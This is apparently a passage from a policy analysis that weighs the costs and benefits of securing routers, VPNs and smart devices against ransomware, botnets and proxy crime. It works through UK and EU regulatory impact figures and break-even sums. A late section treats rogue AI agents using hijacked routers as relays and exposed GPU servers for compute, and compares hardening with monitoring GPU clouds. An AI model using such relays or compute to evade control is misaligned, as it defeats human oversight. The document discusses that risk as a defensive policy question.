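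**Ransomware.** Criminals who lock a company's files and demand payment often get in through its network equipment, but sources disagree widely about how often. At-Bay, the insurer behind the $508,000 average, found that attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff log in from outside, in 73 percent of its ransomware claims with a known entry point. Its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) attributes none of those claims to email.

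Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 security and IT managers whose organizations had suffered an attack, attributes half of all attacks to email and phishing, and 47 percent to software flaws, stolen logins and guessed passwords. Of the attacks in this second group, 29 percent began at a firewall or VPN and 3 percent at a smart device such as a camera. That works out to about 14 percent of all attacks for firewalls and VPNs, and little more than 1 percent for smart devices.

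The two samples are very different. At-Bay's covers its own policyholders, a third of whose ransomware claims began with equipment from one maker, SonicWall, which a single gang was attacking. Sophos relied on what managers in 17 countries believed had happened. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, across breaches of all kinds, software flaws overtook stolen logins as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. All three sources give companies good reason to secure their firewalls and VPNs, but none suggests that securing home cameras would do much about ransomware.

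**State espionage.** Government hackers target the same equipment. The 2025 edition of Verizon's report found that VPNs and other network-edge devices made up 22 percent of the targets in attacks that exploited a flaw, up from 3 percent a year earlier, according to SecurityWeek. Espionage strengthens the case for hardening, but its losses can't be included in the total because nobody has a credible price for stolen state secrets.

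### Who bears the harm

Owners of hijacked home devices lose very little. In 2018 Kim Fong and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, infected several devices with Mirai in a laboratory and measured the extra electricity and data they used. They then estimated that the 2016 attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs's website had cost the owners of the 24,000 devices involved about $324,000, or $13.50 per device.

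Even this estimate is too high, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), because the extra electricity was negligible and most of the estimate came from data charges that customers with unlimited connections never pay. The attacker had rented the devices for a few hundred dollars, a cent or two each. Akamai, the company protecting the website, estimated that continuing to protect it would have cost millions. If the cost was $2 million, the harm to others was about $83 per device, six times the estimated harm to its owner.

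Households leave devices insecure even when fixing them would benefit society, because the insecurity imposes costs on strangers, which economists call an externality. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) adds that the owner's share of the cost is small enough to go unnoticed.

With ransomware, by contrast, the company with the insecure VPN bears most of the loss. Among At-Bay's smallest customers, with revenue under $25 million, the average ransomware claim was $422,000. If such a company spends $3,000 a year to replace and properly maintain a VPN device, the spending breaks even, without any new liability, if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.7 percentage points.

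Yet companies often fail to protect themselves. According to Verizon's 2025 figures, they fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in such edge devices during the year. A small company may have nobody who knows that the device needs attention. Automatic updates from the device's maker would probably help it more than the threat of another loss.

### What hardening costs

An $80 router that lasts five years costs $16 a year. Muncaster reports advice to replace routers after five to seven years, and an owner who waits the full seven would pay about $11 a year.

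Updating a router by hand can cost the owner more than buying a new one. If each update takes 15 minutes and the owner values an hour at $20, four updates a year cost $20 in time. An automatic update costs the owner nothing and, in the earlier example, costs the maker $2 per router.

Early replacement also creates waste. Under the general subsidy considered earlier, people would buy 28 million extra routers over three years. If each old router weighed half a kilogram, they would discard about 14,000 tonnes of mostly working equipment. Where blocking outside access to an old router's settings is enough to make the router safe, doing so avoids this waste.

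Some owners would lose the freedom to install their own software. A device that accepts only firmware digitally signed by its maker keeps out malware, but also replacements such as OpenWrt. A rule could avoid this by letting the owner unlock the device with a physical button, which an attacker on the internet cannot press.

A duty to replace old equipment would burden poor households most. An $80 router costs 0.4 percent of a yearly income of $20,000 but 0.04 percent of $200,000. Poor families are also more likely to use a second-hand router. A provider that disconnects such a router without offering another may cut off the family's only internet connection, so a replacement scheme should cover the cost for those who can't pay.

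### The official estimates

The British government estimated the effects of its device-security law twice, with very different results. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), by DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, put the costs at £212 million over ten years and the benefits at £7.0 billion. About £170 million of the cost was one-off, including unsold products that shops would have to discard, which the department assumed would be a tenth of their stock.

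Nearly all the benefit depended on assuming that the law would halve the number of cybercrime incidents affecting consumers. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks such assessments, objected that there was little evidence for this. The department removed the benefits from its next version, which turned a large net gain into a net loss of £193.2 million (RPC, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security*, 2023). Because that figure includes costs but no estimate of benefits, it is not evidence that the law does more harm than good.

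The 2021 figures can still show how much the law would have to achieve. If benefits rise in proportion to the incidents prevented, it would break even with

$$50\% \times \frac{£212\text{ million}}{£7{,}020\text{ million}} \approx 1.5\%$$

fewer incidents. The true threshold is probably higher, because the RPC noted that the number of incidents the law had to prevent to cover its costs had risen significantly by 2023. On the other hand, the 2021 benefits left out the gains to wider society, such as fewer flooding attacks, which are a large part of the reason for securing home devices. The law costs businesses £21.8 million a year, less than £1 for each British household, so it could easily pay for itself without coming anywhere near the original assumption.

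The Cyber Resilience Act is much more ambitious. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, about 2 percent of the industry's turnover, and that users would pay some of this through higher prices. It also estimates that the Act would save businesses €180 to €290 billion a year. Even if the full €29 billion recurred every year, the Act would break even with about a sixth of the lower savings estimate.

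But those savings look too high. The same document puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at €5.5 trillion a year. If the EU bears a sixth of that, roughly its share of the world economy, the Act would have to eliminate between a fifth and a third of the EU's cybercrime costs to save that much. The American figures suggest that most reported losses come from scams that secure products would not prevent.

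The European Commission's own reviewers also had doubts. *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) called the cost-benefit analysis in a draft incomplete and asked how robust its figures were and how far product liability already gave manufacturers a reason to protect their customers. If Europe's new liability rules lead a manufacturer to fix a router, crediting the Cyber Resilience Act with the same fix would count the benefit twice.

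### A break-even sum for one router

Replacing a router costs $16 a year, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least $16 of harm a year. The harm a hijacked router must do to reach that threshold depends mainly on how likely the router is to be hijacked. The table assumes that hardening removes the whole risk and that criminals replace half the prevented harm by using other devices.

| Routers covered | Share hijacked at any time | Harm per hijacked router needed to justify replacement ($16 a year) | Harm needed to justify one automatic update a year ($2) |
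|---|---|---|---|
| Already hijacked | 100% | $32 a year | $4 a year |
| Models with a known weakness | 10% | $320 a year | $40 a year |
| All old routers | 1% | $3,200 a year | $400 a year |

A hijacked router probably does more than $32 of harm a year. The four botnets in the March operation had about three million devices and had sent more than 316,000 attack commands. Replacing all of those devices would cost $48 million a year. If the commands represent a year's activity and replacement prevented half of the harm, it would pay for itself if the average attack did about $300 of harm. The average would be that high if just one attack in a hundred cost its victim $30,000, which is consistent with the losses some victims reported.

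The proxy market suggests a higher figure. AnyProxy and 5Socks took in about $6,600 for each place in their proxy pool over some 20 years, or $330 a year. These payments don't measure the harm customers did, and some customers may only have copied public web pages. But a criminal who pays for a hidden connection expects to gain more than it costs, usually at someone else's expense.

On these figures, replacing a router that criminals already control is clearly worthwhile if its owner can be found cheaply. For models with a known weakness, $330 is almost exactly the break-even point, so whether replacement is worthwhile depends on how often criminals hijack them. An automatic update is easily worthwhile in both cases, provided it also removes any malware. Replacing every old router is worthwhile only if each hijacked one does thousands of dollars of harm a year, and there is no good evidence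 that they do.

### Whether hardening distracts from better measures

Someone worried mainly about rogue AI might object that a hardening measure can be a mistake even if it pays for itself. Governments have limited money and attention, and securing routers leaves less of both for monitoring GPU clouds or protecting the weights of the most capable models.

The objection that hardening diverts money from AI safety is weak. Manufacturers, internet providers and telecoms regulators would pay for most hardening, and they would not otherwise spend the money on AI safety. A measure that prevents more harm than it costs also leaves society with more to spend on everything else. The objection is much stronger for a fund set aside for rogue AI. Such a fund could spend $100 million on 1.25 million routers, but this would deprive agents of only some relays, which they could replace within days. The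 same money would pay 100 specialists $200,000 a year for five years to help cloud companies detect agents on their GPUs.

Attention is harder to replace, because lawmakers may pass only one major AI law in a session, and the engineers who could secure a GPU cluster are often the same people who would be patching other equipment. There is also a danger that a government will present a router law as its answer to rogue AI. Device security should therefore go through ordinary cybersecurity policy and be justified as protection against crime. Its effect on AI agents is then an added benefit that nobody has to exaggerate to get the measure adopted.

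### Which measures pay for themselves

| Measure | Main cost | Worthwhile for present-day crime alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique passwords and safe default settings on new devices | Design and testing | Very likely |
| Automatic updates for widely used models | About $2 per device for each update | Very likely |
| Blocking outside access to router settings | Provider's staff time and some exceptions | Very likely |
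| Prompt patching and a second login step for company VPNs and firewalls | Staff time | Yes, mostly for the owner's own benefit |
| Replacing devices already under criminals' control | $80 each, plus finding the owner | Yes |
| Replacing all models with an unfixable flaw | $80 each | Only for models that criminals hijack often |
| The Cyber Resilience Act as a whole | Up to €29 billion | Probably, but the official savings are unreliable |
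| Replacing all old routers | $80 each | No |
| Making households liable for catastrophes | Lawsuits and insurance | No, because it would change few owners' behaviour |

Adding a second login step is an especially cheap improvement. Sophos found that 97 percent of victims whose attackers used stolen logins already had one somewhere, but often not on their VPNs or the pages that control their firewalls.

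Present-day cybercrime is also enough to justify closing an exposed GPU server, which does more than any router programme to keep computing power from AI agents. Requiring a password takes the owner a few minutes, while a stranger who uses the server's A100 half the time takes about $6,500 worth of computing a year at Akash's rental price.
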